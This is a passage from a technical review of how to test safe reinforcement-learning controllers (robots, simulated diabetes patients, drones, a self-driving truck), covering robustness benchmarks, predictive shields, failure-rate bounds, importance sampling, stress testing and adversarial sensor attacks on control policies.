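Each algorithm that learns by interacting with the simulator led on the shift it was intended for, but DR-SAC also led on delayed commands, and ATLA-SA-PPO on altered actions. Among the algorithms that learn from recorded data, different ones led on different shifts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method is meant to handle does not reliably predict its strengths.

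This is a good reason to test a method on every kind of change that matters for its intended use. However, the comparison does not fully explain why some methods did better. ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for plain PPO, and its network retains information from the previous 100 steps. Either difference could account for part of its lead. The ranking also comes almost entirely from one simulated robot.

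The team then applied several changes together to the strongest robust algorithm of each type, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, which learns from recorded data. Both scored less than half as much as under normal conditions, and the combination lowered their scores more than any single change did. On Hopper, delay alone cut the score by about two thirds, because a late correction can make a balancing robot fall.

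### Safe RL on a humanoid and a drawer

The two tasks most relevant to safe RL use more complex simulated robots. A Unitree G1 humanoid has to walk for 20 seconds, and a Franka robot arm has to open a drawer. Chen and colleagues compared five algorithms based on PPO, with three seeds and 128 episodes per setting:

| Algorithm | Treatment of changed conditions | Limits cost? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | No |
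| DR-PPO | Varies the physics at random during training | No |
| ATLA-PPO | Trains against an adversary that distorts observations | No |
| RAMU-PPO | Gives more weight to bad outcomes among several possible next states | Yes |
| SPiDR-PPO | Varies the physics and adds a penalty where the outcome is uncertain | Yes |

SPiDR-PPO simulates the same action under several versions of the physics. If their predictions disagree, it treats the action as more costly.

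On the drawer task, the 14 test conditions were outside the training range. For example, the training delay was at most two steps (33 ms), while two of the tests used delays of 50 and 67 ms. DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. But in 84% of episodes, SPiDR-PPO kept its cost for exceeding the arm's joint limits within a budget of 20, while DR-PPO did so in none.

This clearly shows that success at a task can hide unsafe behaviour. It is weaker evidence that SPiDR-PPO was safe because of how it treats uncertainty. DR-PPO's training ignored cost, so it provided no incentive to respect the joint limits, with or without a shift. The comparison lacks a control such as PPO-Lagrangian with the same random physics and the same budget, which would separate the benefit of limiting cost from the benefit of SPiDR-PPO's extra penalty.

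The constraint is still on expected cost, so it allows some episodes to exceed the budget. SPiDR-PPO exceeded the budget in 16% of episodes, and the 84% that stayed within it may still include violations. If a joint broke the first time it passed its limit, the 84% figure would not show how many arms stayed intact.

The humanoid test delays commands by 20 to 80 ms and counts an episode as safe if the humanoid completes the 20 seconds without falling. The two policies with the highest return in the other tests completed only about a quarter of these episodes. SPiDR-PPO had the highest survival rate, but its cost budget covers joint limits rather than falls, so this result shows a general ability to cope with delay and does not test the constraint.

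The survival rate also combines delays of 20 to 60 ms, which are inside the reference range for training, with a delay of 80 ms, which is outside it. A separate survival rate for each delay would show whether the falls begin at 80 ms or at much shorter delays.

### A controller that meets new patients

In the robot tests, the tester chooses how much to change each parameter, whereas a medical controller faces new physical parameters with every new patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied this problem with simulated diabetes patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

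Insulin lowers blood glucose, and carbohydrates raise it. The policy has to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A level below this range, called hypoglycaemia, is the more urgent danger. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend an insulin dose and a meal size. Its 14 inputs include the glucose reading, its trend and the time until the next scheduled meal, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin or how fast the patient absorbs food.

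The team simulated ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults, each group with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes without a pump. They trained each of eight safe RL algorithms on one patient in each of these nine combinations, then tested the policies on the other nine patients in the same group for seven simulated days.

Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index measures how dangerous the glucose levels are, and higher values are worse. The results below are averages over all the groups.

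| Algorithm | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: new patients | Risk index: training patient | Risk index: new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
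| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms, all but PCPO, met both on average. On the new patients, none met either requirement. Those seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, and a loss of ten points means an extra 2.4 hours a day outside the range.

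This loss shows that meeting a constraint on one patient is poor evidence of safety for others of the same age with the same type of diabetes. The longer test does not explain the loss, because the results for the training patients also come from seven-day episodes. The loss does not refute a guarantee either, since the training constraint applied to a single patient. Training on several patients might have reduced the loss, but the team used only one to represent situations where patient data are scarce.

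Both measures are averages, so they can hide a short but severe episode of hypoglycaemia. The team reports clinical outcomes on new patients instead of the training cost, so the table does not show whether the policies exceeded their cost limit of 100.

#### Adding a predictive shield

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose over the next two hours. Its predictor is a neural network that combines several typical patterns of glucose response and uses the patient's own data to decide how much weight each pattern gets. At each decision, the shield takes these steps:

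1. It selects the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely to be best, and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. It predicts the glucose level after each combination.
3. It flags a combination if the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold.
4. It lowers the probability of the flagged combinations, and the policy chooses from the adjusted probabilities.

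For comparison, the team tested a rule-based shield that uses fixed thresholds, for example stopping insulin if glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. The table gives time in range on new patients, followed by the reported rate of hypoglycaemic events.

| Setting and algorithm | No shield | Rule-based shield | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, CPO | 82%, 12.4% | 83%, 1.8% | 87%, 5.5% |
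| Type 1, PPO-Lagrangian | 79%, 13.3% | 73%, 3.5% | 86%, 4.0% |
| Type 2 with pump, CPO | 82%, 8.8% | 79%, 3.5% | 95%, 3.9% |
| Type 2 with pump, PPO-Lagrangian | 80%, 6.2% | 73%, 3.7% | 94%, 3.0% |
| Type 2 without pump, CPO | 76%, 16.5% | 77%, 3.7% | 80%, 9.7% |
| Type 2 without pump, PPO-Lagrangian | 78%, 17.4% | 77%, 4.2% | 82%, 9.4% |

The predictive shield raised time in range in all six cases. The abstract reports gains of 13–14% for these two algorithms, but this applies only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. In the other two settings, the gains were between 4 and 8 percentage points.

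The table also shows that the better shield depends on the constraint. In five of the six cases, the rule-based shield led to less hypoglycaemia than the predictive one, but it did so by holding back insulin, which often left glucose too high. For type 1 patients treated by CPO, the rule-based shield raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, while the predictive shield lowered it to 0.2%. Kwon and colleagues reasonably prefer the predictive shield for overall control, but someone whose hard constraint was to avoid hypoglycaemia might prefer the rule-based one.

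Some results also varied widely between runs. For CPO without a pump, the hypoglycaemia rate under the predictive shield was 9.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points. This suggests that a few bad cases account for most of the hypoglycaemia.

In another test, patients followed only some of the recommendations. With the predictive shield, CPO's time in range fell from 83% with full compliance to 81% when patients accepted half of the recommendations, while CRPO's fell from 86% to 77%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team picked the shield strength that gave the best result for each algorithm and level of compliance.

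### Why the predictive shield is not a guarantee

The shield makes a flagged action less likely but does not exclude it. Policies assign a score, called a logit, to each action, and a higher score means a higher probability. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the scores of flagged actions, depending on the algorithm. If the policy gives a risky action a probability p and the rest of the probability belongs to safe actions, the new probability is

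p·e^β / ( p·e^β + 1 − p )

where β is −5, −10 or −15. With β = −5, a risky action with an original probability of 60% ends up at 1%. But if the policy is 99% sure of the risky action, its probability is still 40% after the penalty. With β = −15, it would be about 0.003%. The shield is therefore weakest when the policy is confidently wrong, which is more likely with an unfamiliar patient.

The shield also checks only the insulin doses that the policy ranks highest. If it penalises these, the unchecked doses become more likely to be chosen, although some of them could be worse.

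When glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield stops using forecasts to check the policy's choices. This range spans the 70 mg/dL threshold for hypoglycaemia, so a mistake there could soon cause harm. Kwon and colleagues explain that small errors in this range made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending carbohydrates. Some fixed protections remain. The simulator rejects insulin below 70 mg/dL, and the shield discourages large doses between 70 and 180 and strongly favours carbohydrates below 60.

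Kwon and colleagues prove a safety result for actions that pass the predictive check. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than ε in the next two hours. Under that assumption, if the shield permits only actions whose predicted glucose stays above 70 + ε, actual glucose stays above 70 with probability at least 1 − α.

ε is 10 mg/dL when the threshold is 80 mg/dL. If the predicted minimum is 82 mg/dL and the prediction is at most 10 mg/dL too high, the actual minimum is at least 72 mg/dL. The proof is simple and correct, but the theorem does not fully apply to the shield in the experiments because that shield does not strictly block actions.

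A margin of 10 may well also be too small. The team chose it as roughly twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL. That figure describes typical errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest overestimate in two hours. In a separate test, the mean absolute error was above 10 in five of the nine patient groups, and about 30 for children with type 1 diabetes. If these figures are also in mg/dL, errors larger than the margin are common in some groups.

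Finally, α applies to each of the 2,016 decisions in a week. Even with α = 1%, the theorem would allow about 20 of them to be followed by hypoglycaemia within two hours. The shield is therefore better understood as reducing average risk, which the experiments support fairly well, at least for simulated patients.

### Choosing a realistic range

Measurements are the best basis for choosing the range of changes to test. Chen and colleagues used hardware logs to measure the execution delay (83 ms) and command error (0.020 radians) of a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. They set these values as the second of four levels, so the simulated tests include conditions both milder and more severe than the real ones.

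If no measurements exist, testers can borrow ranges from similar machines. One of the combined tests on Hopper uses ranges from an earlier humanoid project, such as 81% to 117% of the normal mass for each body part. But borrowed ranges can be far wider than any manufacturing tolerance. The settings for a simulated pushing arm let the mass of a link vary from 3% of normal to 32 times normal.

Round percentages are convenient for comparing algorithms but may be unrelated to the intended use. Gravity varies by less than 1% over the Earth's surface, so a test at 60% of normal gravity is mainly useful as a general check of robustness. A small change can also do more harm than a large one. In the test with the battery, blurring the camera images changed them by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much and had almost no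 effect on performance.

For medical controllers, the range should come from the people who will use them. The diabetes testbed takes its virtual patients from an established family of simulators, and the adults weigh between 63 and 111 kg. This is more realistic than changing each parameter by 20%, because a real person's parameters are related. But nine new patients per age group are too few to include many unusual metabolisms. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the shield's forecasts wrong.

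A tester who knows how likely each change is can use the violation curve to calculate an overall violation rate. Suppose 70% of a drone's flights have no loss of thrust, 20% have a 10% loss, 9% have a 20% loss, 0.9% have a 30% loss and 0.1% have a 40% loss. Controller X would then have a violation in 0.09% of flights and controller Y in 3.6%. Y's rate is about 40 times X's, although their averages were the same when every level of thrust loss counted equally.

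This estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If a loss of 40% is ten times as common as the tester thought, the rate for X rises to about 0.5%, while the rate for Y barely changes. X is still safer, but its safety depends heavily on how often severe damage occurs, which is usually the hardest probability to measure.

### Does every method fail if pushed far enough?

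Any controller will fail these tests if the change is large enough. A drone whose motors can lift at most twice its weight cannot hover after losing more than half its thrust, however good its policy is. Results beyond that point reflect the drone's physical limits and can't be used to judge the learning algorithm.

This is a good reason to calculate the physical limit before the test, where possible, and mark it on the curve. A failure is much more informative if another controller stays safe under the same change.

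The objection is weak against the diabetes results, because the new patients came from the same age groups and had the same types of diabetes as the training patients, and such a controller is meant to treat them. It is also weak against any failure within the range of conditions a guarantee assumes, however unlikely those conditions are.

Tests outside the assumed range should measure how far conditions can move from normal before violations become frequent. A robot that starts to fall at a delay of 80 ms has a comfortable margin if its real delay is always below 20 ms, but not if the delay sometimes reaches 70 ms. Testers should choose which range to test before they see the results, and publish the violation rate across the whole range. Otherwise they could make almost any method look safe by stopping just before it fails, or dangerous by continuing until it does.

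## Estimating rare failures

A policy that fails in one episode out of 10,000 has a 99% chance of completing 128 episodes without a failure. For a dangerous machine, that failure rate may still be far too high. Testers can run many more trials, make failures more common in a way they can correct for afterwards, or search for failures directly.

### The bound after n clean trials

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of episodes, and the outcome of one episode does not affect the next. The chance that n episodes all pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

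(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n.

A policy with a failure rate above the bound would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the tester knew about the policy beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
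|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

CRAX scores a policy on 128 episodes, so even a record with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3%. For a drone with ten-second episodes, 128 episodes are 21 minutes of flight, and a 2.3% failure rate would mean about eight failures per hour.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 episodes with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The tester should choose the number of episodes in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the bound is low enough gives a bad policy several chances to pass.

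The same reasoning applies to a rate per hour. Showing that a machine fails less than once in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a failure, or 342 years. A thousand identical machines running at once could do it in about four months.

### Failure rates in safety standards

Industrial standards set targets this low. ISO 13849 defines five performance levels, from a to e, for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The first two columns below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, which reproduces the table in the standard's 2006 edition. The other columns show the result of applying the 3/n bound to the highest rate each level permits.

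| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 |

IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs). According to a table from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the same as level d, for functions that have to act more than once a year. For functions that act less often, SIL 2 instead allows at most one failure per 100 demands. About 300 trials without a failure would show that a function meets this limit, so an emergency stop is much easier to test than a policy that steers all day.

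Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that these rates measure how often a safety-related system fails in a hazardous way and cannot carry out its safety function, not how often accidents happen. Engineers assess the probability of failure for each component and combine the results, rather than waiting 342 years to observe the rate directly.

That calculation can cover failures of the computer that runs a neural network, but not the network's own mistakes. A policy can steer into an obstacle while every hardware component works. One practical advantage of a separate safety filter is that engineers can assess a small, fixed program and its hardware more easily than a large learned policy.

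### Driving to Safety

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the same bound to self-driving cars. It gives the bound as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, n is the number of miles and C is the confidence level.

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for self-driving cars is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles.

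Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than putting a bound on it. To estimate it to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths. Less severe outcomes are easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches them on injuries.

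The calculation also assumes that the car does not change during testing. If the developer retrains the driving policy after 100 million miles, those miles are evidence about the old policy, and they support the new one only if there is a separate reason to think it is at least as safe.

### Why the next seed needs its own test

Policies from the same training method can have very different failure rates. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested five separate agents on each of two simulated tasks. In the driving task, the expected number of random episodes before a failure ranged from 200 for the worst agent to 2,700 for the best, so a tester who evaluated only the best agent would have underestimated the worst agent's failure rate by a factor of 13. In a task where a humanoid had to stay standing, the expected number ranged from 60,000 to 180,000.

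Suppose a team trains five policies from different seeds and runs each for 10,000 episodes without a failure. Together, the 50,000 episodes give an upper bound of 0.006% on the average failure rate of those five policies. But the team has only five trials of the training process. If it counts a seed as bad when its policy fails too often, up to 45% of future seeds could still be bad after five good ones. Reducing this bound to 5% would take 59 good seeds, even if each policy's failure rate were known exactly.

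The number of training seeds needed depends on the claim. An operator who intends to use one fixed network can test that network thoroughly and ignore those trained from other seeds. A researcher who claims that an algorithm produces safe policies needs many seeds, and running more episodes per seed is a poor substitute.

### Importance sampling

If failures occur only in rare conditions, a simulator can produce those conditions more often. The tester then has to correct for the change, since otherwise the estimated failure rate would be much too high. Importance sampling makes this correction by giving each trial a weight:

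estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · Fᵢ, where w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

Here xᵢ is the condition in trial i, such as the strength of a gust. Fᵢ is 1 if the policy fails in that trial and 0 otherwise. f gives the probability density of each condition in normal use, and q gives its density in the test. If the test makes a condition 1,000 times as common as normal, each failure under that condition counts as one thousandth of a failure.

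Suppose a drone meets one gust per flight. The gust's strength follows a standard normal distribution, and the drone crashes if that strength exceeds 4. The probability of a crash is then 3.2 in 100,000.

With plain sampling, the tester draws gusts at their normal frequency and counts the crashes. If p is the crash rate, the relative standard error after n flights is √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p flights, or 3.2 million if p is about 1 in 32,000. The tester would expect to see about 100 crashes in those flights.

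With importance sampling, the tester can draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that about half the flights end in a crash. The weight of a gust of strength x is

w(x) = exp(8 − 4x)

A crash at a strength of 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and one at 5 has a weight of 0.000006. The per-flight variance of the weighted results is about 4.5 times the square of the crash rate. Estimating the crash rate with a relative error of 10% therefore takes 4.5/0.01, or about 450 flights, which is about 7,000 times fewer than with plain sampling.

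The reduction in flights depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the drone also crashes in gusts stronger than 4 from the opposite direction, which count as strengths below −4. The true crash rate is then twice as high. But a distribution centred on 4 almost never produces a gust below −4, so 450 flights would still give an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000. The calculated error would also still be about 10%, so the results would not reveal the mistake. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns that the method can fail when the test distribution does not cover the relevant conditions well.

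One remedy is to draw half the gusts around 4 and half around −4. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) develops mixtures of this kind for problems with many variables and applies them to a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

Problems with many variables are harder because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights at all its steps. If a drone meets 1,000 independent gusts in an episode and the tester shifts the average of each by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the weights of typical episodes differ by a factor of several hundred, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

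### Learning from the failures of weaker policies

Nobody knows in advance which conditions make a neural network fail. To find these conditions, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a second network on the agent's training records, which contain many failures because an agent fails much more often early in training. The second network predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.

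In the driving task, the starting condition is the shape of the track, and hitting a wall is a failure. In the humanoid task, it is the initial position of the joints, and falling is a failure. To find a failure, the team generated many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The first two rows of the table show medians over the five agents.

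| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided by the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of evaluations. The team used importance sampling and scaled the normal frequency of each starting condition in proportion to the square root of its predicted risk. A condition with a predicted risk of 4% therefore appeared twice as often, relative to normal, as one with a risk of 1%.

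The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of up to several thousand, but it reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. The reduction was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to account for every weakness, whereas identifying one is enough to find a failure.

The humanoid trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, but random testing would need about 330,000 for a 95% chance of observing even one failure. When the team compared 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training, 36 never failed under random testing, so the team could not tell which was most reliable. With the predictor, the team selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

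The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training removes all the early weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor will direct testing to the wrong places. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also tested the method only on ordinary RL agents with no safety constraint.

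### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

Falsification is the search for a counterexample, a single case in which a system does not meet its specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that falsification is easier than verification and requires fewer assumptions about the system. To test a drone, a search program could vary the gusts and keep those that bring the drone closest to an obstacle. The program can measure its progress by the distance to the obstacle, even before the first collision.

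A plain search for failures may find only unrealistic ones, such as a hurricane that starts and stops within a second. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lee and colleagues used it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision.

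The method is a form of RL. An adversary chooses the disturbance at each step and gets a higher reward for likely disturbances and for failures. Suppose a drone crashes if, over four steps, it meets either one gust of strength 4 and otherwise still air, or four gusts of strength 1. If gusts are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the second sequence is about 400 times as likely as the first, so the adversary should learn to produce it.

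#### A commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner uses rules rather than RL, but the study shows how such a search works on a system that rarely fails. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane on a highway. The adversary controls random errors in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

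At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the probability density of the error it chose. If the episode ends without a collision, it also receives

−α − c · d_min

where d_min is the shortest distance between the vehicles. With the team's settings of α = 5,000 and c = 1,000, a near miss at 2 m leads to a penalty of 7,000.

The team compared this with random errors and with a diffusion model, a generative network that produces sequences of errors. The model is trained on the 30% of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, and the process is repeated.

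| Method | Training episodes | Test episodes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6% is the adversary's success rate and does not measure how often the truck would crash in normal use. The random test is better evidence of that rate, with an upper bound of 0.15%. But the adversary found collisions that the random test missed. Even testing it for 300 episodes took about a fifth as long as the random test, or just over half as long with training included.

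The diffusion model found fewer collisions than the adversary, but its error sequences were more likely and more varied. The adversary mostly repeated one pattern. Its errors may have been less likely partly because it received a large penalty for failing to cause a collision, which made even very unlikely errors worthwhile. In preliminary runs, reducing this penalty, α, to 500 led to more likely errors but fewer collisions.

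#### Five search methods against random testing

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five search methods with random testing on ordinary RL agents. They gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times. The table shows the average number of tests and distinct crashes for a two-legged walker and for a car in the CARLA driving simulator.

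| Method | Walker: tests | Walker: crashes | Car: tests | Car: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |

On the walker, four of the five methods found fewer crashes than random testing, mainly because their calculations left less time for tests. QDFuzz caused a crash in 5.6% of its tests, compared with 1.8% for random testing, but it ran less than a third as many. It could be the better choice if each test took a long time or cost a lot of money.

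The walker failed in 1.6% of random tests and the car in 7.2%, so random testing quickly found many crashes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about policies that fail once in 100,000 episodes, for which random testing would find about four crashes in the same 12 hours.

### Sensor errors chosen to make safe RL fail

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested safe RL policies, which those three studies did not. It used a PID version of PPO-Lagrangian on six tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym. In the Run tasks, the robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the Circle tasks, it must follow a circle that lies partly outside the safe area.

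At each step, an attacker can change every sensor reading by up to 0.05 for the car, or 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged Ant, without changing the robot's true state. In one attack, the attacker chooses the readings that lead the policy to the action with the highest predicted cost, and in another, to the action with the highest predicted reward. The table shows average costs over five seeds, with 50 episodes per seed. The last column is for policies trained against the attack that raises cost.

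| Task | No attack | Attack that raises cost | Attack that raises reward | Attack that raises reward, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Run | 0.2 | 184 | 184 | 0.02 |
| Drone Run | 0 | 79 | 79 | 13 |
| Ant Run | 1.3 | 66 | 121 | 5.3 |
| Car Circle | 1.3 | 39 | 89 | 9.0 |
| Drone Circle | 4.6 | 24 | 20 | 11 |
| Ant Circle | 4.5 | 67 | 81 | 9.0 |

The policies had near-zero cost under normal conditions, but small errors at the right moments caused many violations. Training with random errors of the same size did not protect policies on Car Run, where the cost under attack was still 184. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for searching for harmful errors, in both training and testing.

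Liu and colleagues prove that any policy that obtains more reward than the best safe policy must exceed the cost limit. This is why an attack that increases reward is so harmful: it pushes the policy towards breaking that limit. On Car Run, the average return rose from 561 to 625 under attack, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing better.

Adversarial training greatly reduced the violations but did not eliminate them in most tasks. It also reduced the return under normal conditions, by 10% on Car Run and 56% on Drone Circle.

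These costs come from an attacker that knows the policy and its internal estimates of reward and cost, and that chooses the worst error it can find at every step. A faulty sensor would not cause the same costs. If PPO-Lagrangian had a guarantee that covered every error up to a certain size, these attacks would refute it. It has no such guarantee, so the attacks only show that the policies had little safety margin.

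Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that an attacker needs much less information. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the task, but no access to the policy. It uses the episodes and simulator to learn a model of the robot's motion, an approximate constraint and a substitute policy. It then develops attacks on the substitute and applies them to the real policy.

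The tests covered four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and one driving map, with three sizes of error for each. In 12 of the 15 cases, the attack did more harm than every other attack with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also did more harm than attacks that used the policy's own estimates of reward and cost. Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The main comparison used one policy per task, so it provides limited evidence about policies trained with other seeds.

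Fan and colleagues also point out that total cost can understate harm. If an attack makes the robot crash early, the episode ends and the total may be lower than without the attack. They therefore also report violations per step and early terminations.

Some researchers include the adversary in training. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an adversary to eight speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and reports near-zero safety costs for its own algorithm over five seeds. A policy that learned to resist one adversary may still be vulnerable to another, so the final test should use an adversarial search that was not used in training.

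### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures simply because it was done badly. In the truck study, the adversary caused collisions in 96% of episodes in a preliminary run with a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% with a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.00005, although the truck was the same. With slightly worse settings, the team might have found no collisions.

The type of attack matters too. Liu and colleagues also trained drone policies on the Run task with random sensor errors. Under the attack that raises cost, these policies had an average cost of only 0.04. Under an attack that changes the policy's actions as much as possible, but does so only in risky situations, their cost was 31. A tester who tried only the first attack would have thought the policies were safe.

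The 3/n bound also does not apply to a search, because it requires independent trials under normal conditions, and in a search the choice of each trial depends on earlier ones. If an adversary tries a thousand times to make the system fail and never succeeds, that does not show that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

Combining methods helps, since Kang and colleagues found that different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the hardest tasks and, if these reveal no failures, spreading the tests evenly over the possible conditions. It also helps to check the search by deliberately weakening the controller, for example by making it brake late in one rare situation, and seeing whether the search finds the fault.

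### When a failure is unrealistic

Some of the failures a search finds are unavoidable. The diffusion model in the truck study produced nine collisions in 300 episodes. Avoiding four of them would have required the truck to brake at more than 7 m/s², which it could not do. Warner and colleagues count the other five as failures of the planner.

Kang and colleagues filter out impossible cases by giving the same situation to a second, very reliable policy. They count a crash only if the second policy succeeds. This check is practical, but it also discards situations where both policies make the same avoidable mistake.

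Other failures are possible but too unlikely to matter, and the tester needs a realistic model of the disturbances to identify them. Warner and colleagues assumed a limit on sensor accuracy rather than measuring the truck's sensors, and argue that a sensor within that limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model draws a new error at every step, while a real sensor can be wrong in the same direction for several seconds. Such an error can be more dangerous than independent errors of the same typical size, so the argument does not cover every sensor that meets the limit.

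### Errors in the simulator

Both importance sampling and searches depend on the simulator's accuracy. A search may find a collision that real physics would prevent, or miss one because the simulator leaves out the relevant effect. Repeating a suspicious case in a more detailed simulator can expose a false collision, but it does little to reveal the collisions that the search missed.

Estimates of rare failure rates also depend heavily on the assumed distribution. In the drone example, the crash rate was 3.2 in 100,000. If the standard deviation of real gusts is 10% larger than in the simulator, the true rate is about 14 in 100,000, more than four times as high. If it is 20% larger, the true rate is about 13 times as high. The relative error calculated from the 450 simulated flights would still be 10%, because it covers only random variation among those flights.

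More simulated flights cannot correct this. The tester needs better data about the wind, especially its strongest gusts, which are as rare in the data as in flight. At a rate of 3.2 in 100,000, the tester would need about 3.2 million independent measurements to record 100 of them.

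## Trials on robots and operating plant

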